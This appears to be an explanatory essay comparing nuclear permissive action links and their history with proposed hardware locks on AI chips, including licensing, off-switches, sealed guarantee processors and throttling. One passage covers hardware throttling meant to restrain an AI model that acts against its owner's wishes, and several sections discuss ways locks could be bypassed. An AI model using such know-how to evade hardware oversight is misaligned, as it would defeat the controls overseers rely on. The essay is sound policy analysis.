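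Stevens observes that a close colleague of the inventor succeeded where independent outsiders failed, because he knew so much about small electromechanical switches. People usually expect outsiders to provide the best test. Sandia still hired outside firms as well to attack its later designs, from July 1963 to November 1965, because it feared that its own staff had become too specialized. The engineers had no performance specification to test against, because nobody had defined the threats or the right responses to them. Taylor had made much the same complaint in 1962.

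By the late 1980s, specialists believed that even someone with a stolen weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. Bellovin writes, slightly more cautiously, that bypassing the Category F lock does not "appear to be possible". Nobody outside the classified programme can check either statement. Both concern the newest locks, so they are little evidence about the older mechanical ones.

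### Why strong links and weak links are not locks

A modern nuclear weapon also contains switches that stay open until they receive a special signal, and parts designed to fail under stress. These are safety devices meant to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, although the switches resemble a PAL and the parts that fail resemble a tamper response.

According to the Department of Defense, designers enclose the parts critical to detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity, such as lightning. A *strong link* is a robust switch that acts as the gate in this barrier. Each weapon has two strong links, and both must operate before the weapon can detonate. One responds to a signal that expresses human intent, and the other to a signal that the weapon usually generates itself when its sensors detect the right flight path. A missile warhead, for example, should undergo strong acceleration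 and then free fall.

A *weak link* is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early under heat or impact. In a fire, the barrier and the strong links might eventually fail, but the weak link should fail first and leave the weapon unable to detonate.

The limit for accidents is one chance in a million, and the limit for normal conditions is one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. A weapon needs two strong links to meet the accident limit, because tests and analysis can show only that a single strong link will fail less than once in a thousand accidents. Two links reach one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) if they fail independently, so designers give them different signal patterns.

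A strong link guards against accidents. It responds to a 24-bit signal of human intent, which engineers chose because no fire, crash or short circuit is likely to imitate it. The switch jams if a single bit is wrong, much like a PAL that allows only one try, and the Department of Defense compares it to a combination lock. But Bellovin notes that the pattern is unclassified, which would make no sense if its purpose were to stop a thief.

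Flight-path sensors are harder to classify as safety or control devices. The Department of Defense credits them with both functions, since a thief who has a warhead but no missile canneasily reproduce the flight the sensors are designed to detect. But they began as a safety measure. Sandia's engineers described them to the military as "goofproofers", and according to the National Security Archive, air force officers replied that they had no personnel who goofed off.

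The PAL came out of this safety work. Flight sensors did not work on demolition charges, which soldiers put in place by hand, so Donald Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, invented a switch that would respond to a coded electrical signal from outside the weapon. Two of his colleagues mentioned the switch to Harold Agnew in a routine briefing in 1960. The switch gave Agnew the idea for the device he proposed after touring the NATO bases that December.

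Sandia has nevertheless kept safety and use control apart ever since, with separate hardware and separate groups of designers. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the weapon is irrevocably on its way, while a use-control switch should close as soon as possible after authorization arrives, so that the weapon is ready. A single switch could not do both well. In 1967 Jack Howard, a senior Sandia official, urged Edward Teller to think carefully before supporting a Livermore safety device that would have combined the two functions. DoD calls use control and safety "inseparable", but designers can make the safety checks that it requires and still use separate switches.

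Preventing unauthorized use could conflict with preventing accidents on NATO's alert aircraft. Ageing F-4 fighters carried the B61-5 bomb but had no equipment to send it the human-intent signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal from the ground when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be the latest practicable time. The air force instead bypassed the safety switch when it loaded the bombs. The aircraft then stood on alert with the coded locks closed but one of the two safety devices out of action, so the bombs were protected against a disloyal pilot but less well protected against a fire.

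### Who kept and changed the codes

Sandia's blackhatters tested only the hardware. Even a lock that withstands every attack gives no protection if the wrong person learns the code, and military staffs were mainly responsible for keeping the code safe. Don Cotter and Leon Smith, the engineers who had briefed Agnew, went to Europe to help American officers design the first system for managing the codes and releasing them when the president authorized it.

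Americans held the codes, but public information about how they were distributed and stored is patchy. The codes seem to have been fairly widely distributed, though not as far down as the commanders of individual weapons. Bellovin found that air bases stored them in encrypted form, and that they were among the first things a base had to destroy in an emergency. Encryption lets a base keep a code close at hand without being able to read it. Bellovin infers that the message authorizing an attack might carry the key to decrypt the codes. There was lasting dispute over how many people should be able to read a code, and at what level of command.

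Unlike the codes that unlock a weapon, the codes that the president carries only authenticate his orders. President Carter's card once went to the dry cleaner's in a suit. Anyone who found it could perhaps have tried to impersonate him, but could not have used it to unlock a bomb.

Staff also had to change the PAL codes from time to time, because people who have learned the codes still know them after they leave. Recoding carries its own risk, since whoever brings the new code to the weapon could copy it on the way. For decades the recoding equipment came from different generations, was made for different weapons, and became increasingly hard to maintain.

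Sandia began work on a replacement in 1995, and it went into operation in Europe in November 2001. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* describes field equipment that fits into a small suitcase, with matching systems at headquarters. Staff use the equipment to plan, store, change and track codes, and to lock or unlock the weapons. The main advance is that a modified B61 bomb can receive a new code in encrypted form, so the technician who connects the suitcase and changes the code never sees it.

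## How proposed chip locks compare with the nuclear lock

Unlike a PAL, most proposed chip locks do not depend on keeping the unlocking message secret. A regulator signs the message with a private key, a long secret number, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key that anyone may know. Someone who intercepts the message learns nothing that would help them forge another.

As of April 2026, none of the proposed chip locks had been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI hardware and found that embedded off-switches, on-chip metering and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) were technically plausible but had no working prototypes. Ansari was more hopeful about licence checks that build on security features already in commercial chips, because they would need engineering but no fundamental research. A July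 2026 proposal would slow chips down instead of stopping them, but its inventors have tested it only in simulation.

### Offline licensing in firmware

Offline licensing grants a chip a fixed amount of computation for each signed licence and needs no network connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out to describe the simplest possible version, which a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and states how many clock cycles (the basic ticks of a processor) the chip may run. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

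1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to the regulator and asks for a licence. An email would do, so the chip itself can stay disconnected.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for that chip, and the owner loads it.
3. When the chip starts up, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
4. The firmware checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity and the serial number, which must be higher than any the chip has used before.
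5. The chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a usage counter and begins normal work. The counter falls with every cycle.
6. At zero, the chip stops computing until it has another valid licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows a million billion cycles. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip that runs at about 1.4 billion cycles a second, would use them up in just over eight days. Any cycles left on a licence are lost when the chip is switched off.

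A lock that counts cycles does not need a trustworthy clock. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, describes offline licences that carry both a budget and an expiry date, but the date is useful only if the owner cannot turn back the chip's clock. Without a date, an owner can hoard licences and keep running the chip after the regulator has stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that, before granting more licences, the regulator require signed proof from the chip that it has used its old ones.

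The scheme also depends on the chip's memory. Without a record of used licences, a chip would accept the same one indefinitely. If it accepted old firmware, its owner could reinstall a version from before the lock existed. Rollback protection prevents this by storing the lowest permitted firmware version in memory whose value can only increase. Petrie suggests recording used licences in the same way, although a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits of such memory to spare. If each licence used one of 100 spare bits, a chip with a five-year working life would need licences that lasted about 18 days each. With longer licences, a regulator would have to wait longer for a chip to stop.

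Signed firmware, rollback protection and protected memory are fairly common features, and Nvidia's published description of its H100 chip suggests it has all three. Petrie guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and deploy the system within a year. He thought this would probably be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining restrictions Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a licence check doesn't have to recognize what kind of work the chip is doing.

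The closest thing on the market is Intel On Demand, a commercial lock that keeps some features of Intel processors switched off until the customer has a licence for them. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, likened their own licensing scheme to it. Ansari describes that scheme, in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. A customer who broke Intel's lock would get some features without paying for them. A government's lock on AI chips would have to withstand people with much more to gain, and Petrie concedes that his firmware version is open to physical attack.

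### Off-switches spread across the chip

The firmware design checks the licence in only one place, so an attacker who defeats that check controls the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed thousands of checks instead. Small circuits called security blocks would be spread across the chip, and each would control a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

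Each block generates a random number and sends it, through the chip's owner, to the authority with a request for permission. The authority signs a licence for that number alone. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory wired permanently into the circuit, then adds to its usage allowance. The allowance falls with each operation, and when it reaches zero the block stops doing its share of the work. Because each request uses a new number, an old licence won't work and the block doesn't need to remember which ones it has used.

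The allowance also starts at zero whenever the power comes on. Petrie chose a switch that stops the chip by default because an authority can control the signal that keeps a chip running, but cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Owners may find the communication harder to accept, because each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to obtain its licences. An operator who has cut a data centre off from the internet to protect its secrets might well worry that other data could leave with those numbers.

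Thousands of identical blocks would share any mistake in their design. Petrie therefore wants each chip to have several kinds of block, including ones that use different signature methods and ones that use no cryptography. The blocks have to be built into the chip during manufacturing, which requires several years and the help of the leading chip designers. So far Petrie has published a design and an analysis of possible attacks, and nobody is known to have made a chip with the blocks.

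### A sealed enclosure with a second processor

A flexHEG would put the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, along with a second processor that checks and enforces agreed rules. An early sketch, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), had a "compliance processor" that instructions had to pass through before the main chip could run them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. They call the second processor a guarantee processor and place it between the AI chip and the outside world.

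The guarantee processor can prove a claim without enforcing anything. Suppose a developer wants to show that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation. Each processor keeps a signed tally of the operations its chip contributed, the processors add up the tallies, and the developer receives a certificate that the total was below the limit. The certificate need not reveal the exact total or anything else about the model. A purely mathematical proof could in principle support some such claims without new hardware, but *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

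The same hardware can also enforce rules. The guarantee processor would block any operation that broke them, such as continuing a training run past a size limit without a licence. Both the licence and any change to the rules might need signatures from several governments. To keep owners from avoiding new rules, the processor could stop the chip if the owner didn't install an update within, say, three months.

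FlexHEG can disable much less of a chip's function than the other licensing designs do. A chip with a lapsed licence might still be allowed to work in a small cluster or run models that the authorities had already approved as safe. A PAL has no such partial setting because a nuclear weapon has no harmless use to permit.

If sensors detected someone breaking into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), proving claims about past work requires only that a break-in leave marks an inspector can find. Promises about future work also require this tamper response, because otherwise the owner could remove the guarantee processor and carry on.

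Enclosures of this type already protect small processors that handle cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest American security rating, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM model, and it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. AI chips are harder to enclose because one chip may give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure has to let that heat out, perhaps with a flow of air or liquid, while keeping an attacker's tools out.

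Petrie and Aarne hoped to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, at an extra cost of perhaps 1 or 2%. Engineers have built prototypes of related parts, including a device that measures a chip's power use from outside, but judging by Ansari's survey, the 2027 target looks out of reach. Ansari also notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its data passed through a second processor.

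### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

The other designs target people who should not have the chip or who want to use it in a forbidden way. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, with two colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) addresses the risk from the AI model itself. A model that runs with its owner's permission may still act against the owner's wishes, and it shares a computer with the software meant to restrain it. The paper proposes building the restraint into the hardware and applying it by degrees, so that an operator who suspects a problem need not shut everything down.

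The proposed controls limit the chip's access to its own memory. They can reduce the amount of fast memory available, delay each request to it, space out the memory's replies, or restrict access to the smaller memories beside the processing cores. A language model first reads the prompt and then writes an answer piece by piece, and these stages use memory differently. Delaying requests mainly slows the writing of the answer, while the other controls mainly slow the reading of the prompt. At the strictest setting tested, one-eighth of the normal resource, each control cut the speed of the stage it targets by 63% to 80%.

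In normal operation, nobody requests permission. When something goes wrong, either a trusted authority sends a signed order to slow down or a detector on the chip raises an alarm. The chip validates the order and withholds part of its memory. Ma and Forzani assume that the signature check and the detector exist and design only the slowdown. They tested it in a simulation of an A100, where each control needed very little extra circuitry and took effect in a small fraction of a second. Scientific and graphics programs mostly slowed down far less than the language model they tested, with one clear exception.

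Ma and Forzani's design is the least like a PAL, because the chip runs at full speed unless it receives an order to slow down. An owner who wanted full speed could try to block an order sent from outside, and Petrie chose a switch that stops by default because of this problem. Ma and Forzani also assume that neither a person nor a model can alter the chip's hardware. Their controls would therefore suit an owner who fears the model and cooperates with the authority. Engineers could perhaps combine the two approaches by having an expired licence trigger the slowdown.

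### Matching the parts

Most parts of a PAL have a counterpart in at least one of these designs.

| Nuclear weapon | AI chip | What they share | How they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling code | Signed licence | Permission comes from outside the device | The code is secret and works until staff change it. The licence needs no secrecy and covers a fixed amount of work |
| Limit on tries | Rollback protection | Each relies on a record that the holder cannot reset | The limit stops guessing. Rollback protection stops a return to old firmware |
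| Switch buried in the weapon | Blocks distributed across the chip | Reaching the lock risks damaging the device | The weapon has one switch to bypass, and the chip has thousands |
| Protective skin with a tamper response | Sealed enclosure | A break-in disables the device | The chip's enclosure must also let out a great deal of heat |
| Group codes | Fleet keys, each of which signs licences for many chips | One secret controls many devices | Each weapon's switch is set to the group code. The signing key never enters the chip |
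| Environmental sensor | Location check | The device tests its surroundings before it works | The sensor works alone. The location check needs a reply from outside |

Rollback protection is more like recoding a PAL than like the PAL's limit on tries. When staff recode a weapon, the old code stops working, just as an old firmware version stops working once the chip's counter has advanced. Chip designers rarely need to limit tries, because nobody can realistically guess a digital signature. The exception is Petrie's block without cryptography, which imposes a one-second delay on each attempt. He estimates that an attacker who had seen five years of licences would still need about a year of guessing to forge one.

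Signatures also limit what a thief can learn from a captured device. A thief who took one weapon apart and found its group code could open every other weapon in the group. A chip that checks signatures contains only the public key, which cannot be used to write licences. The danger is instead that someone steals the private key from the office that holds it and can then license the whole fleet. PAL custodians could change a leaked code, but a public key wired permanently into the silicon cannot be changed, so Petrie suggests using separate keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign together. *Resourced Authority* treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority, and choosing that holder is as much a political question as a technical one.

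Like a weapon's flight sensors, the location check relies on something difficult to fake. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, exchanges signed messages with the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the owner may have delayed it. The check is usually precise enough to identify the country the chip is in. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years, which makes this one of the cheaper proposals. But the landmark's operator could disable a chip by refusing to answer it, while nobody has that power over a warhead's accelerometer.

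### Unlocking one weapon and metering continuous work

A PAL is meant to stay locked for years unless a wartime order comes, but a chip lock has to open repeatedly because AI chips run day and night. In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security blocks each and two licences per block per day, which requires two billion signatures a day. People could not review that many, so computers would have to issue nearly all the licences automatically, with access to a signing key in constant use. That key would probably be harder to protect than a code in a safe. The regulator would exercise its judgement mainly when it added an owner to the list of those whose requests the computers accept, rather than when each licence was issued.

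Daily use of a chip licensing system would give its operators practice and soon reveal its faults, whereas soldiers needed special training codes to practise with a PAL. But any fault that wrongly withheld a licence would also stop someone's legitimate work.

Metering also lets a regulator change its mind during a training run. A nuclear lock cannot stop a bomb that has already been unlocked and dropped, but a large training run lasts long enough that a regulator that learned of a danger halfway through could decline to issue the next licence. Once training ends, the model is a file, and the licence no longer controls it if the owner can copy it to chips without locks. The flexHEG proposal would address this by encrypting the model so that it runs only on other flexHEG chips.

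Distinguishing permitted from forbidden work is also much harder for a chip lock. A PAL cannot distinguish one target from another, but it doesn't have to, because unlocking a nuclear weapon is always a grave step. An ordinary licence lets the chip do anything, from weather forecasting to designing a weapon. The guarantee processor can distinguish more uses, but only when their computations differ. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws, where the chip does the same work whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

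### Locks in the buyer's hands

American custodians guarded the thousands of weapons fitted with PALs, and a PAL had to hold only until soldiers recovered a stolen weapon. AI chips number in the millions and sit in their buyers' data centres. If a buyer tries to break the lock, no one is standing by to recover the chip, so the lock must hold for as long as the chip is worth using.

A company that buys thousands of chips can also practise on them, ruining dozens while it learns how they work, whereas someone who steals a bomb has one device and little time. According to the programme of BSides Las Vegas (2025), a computer security conference, the usual protections have limits against adversaries who have unlimited time to study and alter the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the report of an August 2024 workshop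 of hardware security specialists, likewise lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that still need research.

The designers reply that breaking one chip achieves almost nothing. One stolen nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but O'Gara and colleagues note that developers typically train the most advanced models on very large numbers of chips, in some cases more than 100,000 H100s. Petrie therefore aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and the main opponent he imagines is a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. If such a project found a physical attack that took a skilled team one day per chip, one team would need 27 years to unlock 10,000 chips. Even ten teams would need almost three years, and newer chips would be on sale by then.

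Distributed blocks also make each chip's lock harder to bypass, and the difficulty rises steeply with the number of blocks. If an attacker had to bypass every block, and could bypass any one without damage 99.9% of the time, he would succeed on about 37% of chips with a thousand blocks each, but on only about one in 22,000 chips with ten thousand blocks each. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the success rate, and Petrie writes in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that he must defeat most of them.

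This is a strong response to concerns about physical attacks, and the main reason to think that a chip lock could succeed with weaker protection than a bomb needs. It doesn't apply to attacks that can be repeated with no extra effort. A stolen signing key works on every chip that trusts it. A firmware flaw can be exploited on thousands of machines as easily as on one, and Petrie warns that chips not updated past the faulty version could remain vulnerable indefinitely. Better algorithms will also reduce the number of stolen chips needed to pose a threat, so a lock that is adequate against the theft of 10,000 chips may not stay adequate.

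Ansari proposes a less demanding standard for the hardware, borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors would have to be able to tell afterwards that someone had broken into a chip, but the chip would not have to be impossible to break into. Cameras and seals might be enough, and tampering with a large share of the chips in a data centre would be difficult to hide. But this works only if inspectors can get into the data centre and a violator fears being caught. It would do little to stop a smuggler whose chips inspectors cannot find, or a government that breaks the locks openly.

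### Chips that already work without a lock

Locks built into new chips would not affect chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant share of the world's computing power will stay outside any hardware controls during a long transition, with the share shrinking as buyers replace old chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all the leading designs. Once a new generation is on sale, the previous one takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose its value for the most advanced AI work. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, its chips without flexHEG would lose that value between late 2030 and late 2034, though they would still be useful for smaller jobs.

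Designers have two ways to shorten the wait. They could retrofit some chips, for instance by replacing the network card that connects them to the rest of the data centre with one that contains a guarantee processor. Data-centre operators already swap such cards, but an attacker could detach an added part more easily than one inside the chip. Designers could also use the firmware lock, which is even quicker and needs no new parts, as long as the chip has the right security features.

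Both work only if the chips' owners install them. Even the United States, which was fitting locks to its own warheads, still had some tactical weapons without them twelve years after Kennedy's decision. Petrie suggests that governments could require the firmware update by law, or make it a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. Those conditions would influence a large company that expects to keep buying chips much more than someone who obtained them illegally and has no warranty to lose.

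## The always/never dilemma in nuclear command and in chip locks

Any lock that depends on permission can fail by staying shut for an authorized user or by opening for an unauthorized one. With a nuclear weapon, the first error means that a lawful order to use it fails, and the second means that someone uses it without an order. Strategists call the conflict between preventing these two errors the always/never dilemma. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) defines it as the demand that weapons always launch when ordered but never without proper authorization.

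One device rarely reduces both errors, because a lock responds only to the code. Adding a digit, a key-holder or a level of approval blocks some wrongful attempts, but it also blocks some rightful ones, when a soldier mistypes the digit or the key-holder is dead. Removing a requirement lets more of both through.

Improvements outside the lock can help with both errors. A more reliable radio lets headquarters keep the code to itself with less risk that it won't arrive. In the White House memorandum of May 1962, Wiesner told Kennedy that the new hardware was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. He saw the risk in getting the combination to the custodian, which he considered a problem of communication and management.

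### Positive and negative control

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the dilemma the "always/never problem". Specialists call its two sides positive control, the ability to use the weapons whenever the political leadership orders it, and negative control, the ability to prevent their use at all other times. A PAL is a negative control. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, used "positive control" in another sense. According to the National Security Archive, the command adopted the phrase in 1958 for its control of bombers, which could take off on warning but had to turn back unless they received an order to go on. Requiring that order was a negative control by the definitions above.

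A state that favours negative control has assertive command, which keeps its weapons unusable if the leadership is dead or out of contact. Under delegative command, the people who hold the weapons can use them even then. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, describes assertive forces as failing safe and delegative forces as failing deadly.

Narang thinks this division has misled analysts, because every state must at some point give the soldiers who will fire its weapons the ability to use them, and states differ in when they do so. He puts the Cold War United States among the states that delegated in peacetime, because it trusted its procedures and its people. Pakistan probably keeps tight control in peacetime but would delegate early in a war with India, before Indian attacks could cut its communications. China seems to wait until very late, perhaps until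 after it has suffered a nuclear strike.

Arceneaux associates peacetime delegation with accidents and unauthorized use. Delegating early in a crisis may look to an opponent like preparation for an attack, and it weakens political control just as the situation becomes confused. Late delegation is the safest for everyone else, but it may leave the state unable to answer a first strike.

### What more code-holders would add

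Suppose one officer holds the enabling code. He has a 0.7 chance of surviving an attack and a 0.01 chance of leaking the code before it. If five officers each hold the whole code and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, and the probability that at least one leaks the code is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

| Who can release the code | Chance that someone can release it after an attack | Chance that an outsider gets it |
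|---|---|---|
| One holder | 70% | 1% |
| Either of two holders | 91% | 2% |
| Any one of five holders | 99.8% | 4.9% |
| Two holders, who must act together | 49% | 0.01% |
| Any two of five holders acting together | 96.9% | 0.1% |

Going from one holder to two raises availability by 21 percentage points, but going from four to five raises it by only about 0.6. Either step raises the leak risk by about one point.

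The arrangement in the last row has higher availability and a lower leak risk than a single holder. It assumes that the code is split so that one share reveals nothing about it. Cryptographic methods can do this for a code of any length, but giving each officer some of the digits cannot. The two survivors must also be able to reach each other, or at least the weapon. The dilemma remains because choosing between the two arrangements with five holders still means giving up some availability to reduce the leak risk.

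The weakest assumption is that each officer's death or recruitment is independent of the others'. Five officers in one bunker would probably die together, and the chance of release would then be nearer 70% than 99.8%. If one spy could recruit two of them, the chance of the split code being compromised would be much higher than 0.1%.

The United States tries to measure the "always" side. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Strategic Command, which now directs American nuclear forces, estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit a weapon. It does not combine this figure with the reliability of the weapons themselves, so nobody knows the overall probability that an order would succeed.

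### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The Minuteman is an intercontinental missile that the US Air Force keeps in silos on American soil, where no ally's soldiers could reach it. It entered service in late 1962. In August 1963, the US Department of Defense memorandum *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed the decision on whether to fit the missiles with permissive action links until officials had considered a feasibility report.

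Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, believed he had gotten the locks installed on the missiles. In January 2004 Bruce Blair, a nuclear policy researcher, told him that they were installed but that everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". According to Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), the Strategic Air Command had quietly set the locks to eight zeros because it worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might obstruct a wartime order.

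Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*. He recalled that the launch checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled any digit other than zero.

After the story spread, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

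Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The manual in force in June 1973 describes a panel with eight small code wheels, normally set to 00000000. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch beside the wheels, and the checklist included no step for dialling in a code. The March 1978 manual includes that step. By then the Strategic Air Command had installed new panels, and crews had to wait for a code from higher authority.

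Blair and the Air Force may disagree less than they seem to. The 1978 manual also gives a normal setting for the wheels, a repeated letter and digit that was plainly not the unlock code. The zeros of 1973 could likewise have been a resting position, with the working code stored elsewhere in the equipment. In that case the Air Force's denial would be literally true. But Blair also quotes the command's official history for 1977, according to which the command had to remove the enabling code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". Whatever its digits were, the code had been in the launch centre with the crew. The lock therefore would not have stopped two officers who agreed to launch without an order, which is the important part of Blair's claim.

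According to the history, the command changed its mind because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would have to go on duty more often and would need to sleep during their shifts. With one officer asleep, the two-person rule no longer gave much protection, so the command used the lock to compensate. Blair had been urging the Air Force since 1974 to activate the locks for a different reason, as a barrier against terrorists.

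The unlock code now arrives inside the launch order. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, estimates that Minuteman crews could finish their checklist in little more than a minute after receiving the order, so the lock barely delays them. The crews no longer control the combination. The National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

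### Why the Navy went without locks

For decades the US Navy did not use permissive action links on its nuclear weapons at sea. Locks would have done little to meet the "never" requirement, because no allied troops had custody of the weapons and a thief would have had to capture a warship. They could have undermined the "always" requirement by blocking many authorised uses, because headquarters had trouble reaching submerged submarines even in peacetime. The Navy did lock some weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, when it brought them ashore.

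A missile submarine relied on its crew, rather than a code, to prevent an unauthorized launch. A launch required several keys and announcements over the loudspeakers, and most of the people on board had to take part. This protected strongly against one disloyal officer, but would have been weaker against a captain who convinced his crew that a false order was genuine.

A submarine that can fire without a message from home also protects a country against an attack on its leaders, because the country could still retaliate if they were killed. Narang notes that American missile submarines had this ability during the Cold War and that British ones still have it. The United States later added a coded control to its submarines, and Blair's account of the current launch order includes an unlock code for the firing crews.

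### Authority given in advance

A president who fears that his orders won't get through can issue some of them in advance. In May 1957 Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances when there was no time for him or his successor to decide. Feaver and Geers report in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. Blair says that extensive delegation continued under Ronald Reagan and that the government rolled it back at the end of the Cold War. The accounts probably differ because many of the documents are still secret.

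Some of these instructions went far beyond self-defence. Until at least October 1968, a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. That month Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could respond to one country without attacking the other and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

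Feaver and Geers see several advantages in advance delegation. It is almost free, whereas communications that could survive any attack would be extremely expensive. It keeps the commander's action legal, because he is carrying out an order the president has already given. The president can set the conditions as tightly as he likes and can take back control if communications return. The usual alternative, constitutional succession, might pass power during a nuclear war to an official who knew nothing of the war plans.

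The main objection is that delegation works only if the commander has everything he needs to act. A general with authority but no code could do nothing in the emergency for which the president had given him that authority. He must therefore hold the code and be able to issue an order that his subordinates will accept as genuine. The permissive action link then no longer restrains him, though it still restrains everyone below him.

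For this reason, Feaver and Geers add a third aim to the dilemma, that civilians rather than soldiers should control the weapons. Delegation preserves civilians' authority on paper but gives the practical power to a general. In the Minuteman case, too, a civilian leader believed he had established central control, but the military had arranged things differently.

How much a country should give up for "always" depends on the threat it faces. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System*, Davis (2019), a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the United States can now give more weight to preventing mistakes. He would assume that a response to a surprise nuclear attack could reasonably wait many hours. He would allow launch authority to be delegated in advance only as an option during a high alert, with a possible exception for submarine commanders when tension with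 a major power is severe.

### Locks as a reason to spread weapons more widely

The American armed forces resisted PALs for a long time. They eventually accepted them largely because the locks let commanders disperse weapons and still control their use. Weapons kept in a few depots make good targets, so commanders want to spread them out in a crisis, but doing so also brings them closer to thieves, allied troops and frightened local officers.

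Kennedy's decisions suggest that the locks encouraged riskier deployment to some extent. He stopped additional deployments for allied forces in 1961 and allowed them again in the same directive that ordered the development of PALs. The sleeping Minuteman crews are a clearer case, because there the lock directly replaced another safeguard.

Wider deployment doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a lock. Suppose a lock stops nine out of ten unauthorized attempts, and commanders respond by deploying three times as many weapons. If attempts rise in proportion, the number that succeed still falls by 70%. If the lock stopped only half of attempts, the number that succeed would rise by 50%. Dispersal also improves safety, because officers whose weapons are hard to destroy feel less pressure to use them before losing them.

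The worst case is a weak lock that leaders believe is strong. McNamara thought the Minuteman locks were essential to preventing an unauthorized launch, so he had no reason to ask for other safeguards against one.

Chip locks could have a similar effect on exports. Petrie suggests that manufacturers might accept offline licensing if it allowed them to sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. A government that allowed those sales would be relying on the lock to make them safe. If someone later broke the lock, the chips would already be abroad, with no custodians to bring them back.

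### Always and never for computation

For a chip lock, "never" means nobody carries out a prohibited training run, and "always" means permitted work continues without interruption. "Always" matters far more often for a chip than for a nuclear weapon, because a chip is in use every day and a wrongful stoppage immediately costs its owner money.

Designers must decide what the chip does when its permission system breaks down. It can stop working (fail-locked), as in Petrie's offline licence, or keep working (fail-open), as in Ma and Forzani's throttling design.

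| What happens | Fail-locked chip | Fail-open chip |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's signing service breaks down | Permitted work stops when the current licences run out | Permitted work continues |
| The owner blocks the regulator's messages | Prohibited work stops | Prohibited work continues |
| The regulator ceases to exist | The chip becomes useless unless someone else can sign licences | The chip runs without restriction |

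When messages stop arriving, a chip cannot distinguish an honest breakdown from one the owner caused deliberately. A design that fails open to tolerate honest breakdowns therefore also lets a dishonest owner escape the lock by causing one. Failing locked is the natural choice for a regulator mainly concerned with prohibited training, but it means that breakdowns also lock the chips of owners who have done nothing wrong.

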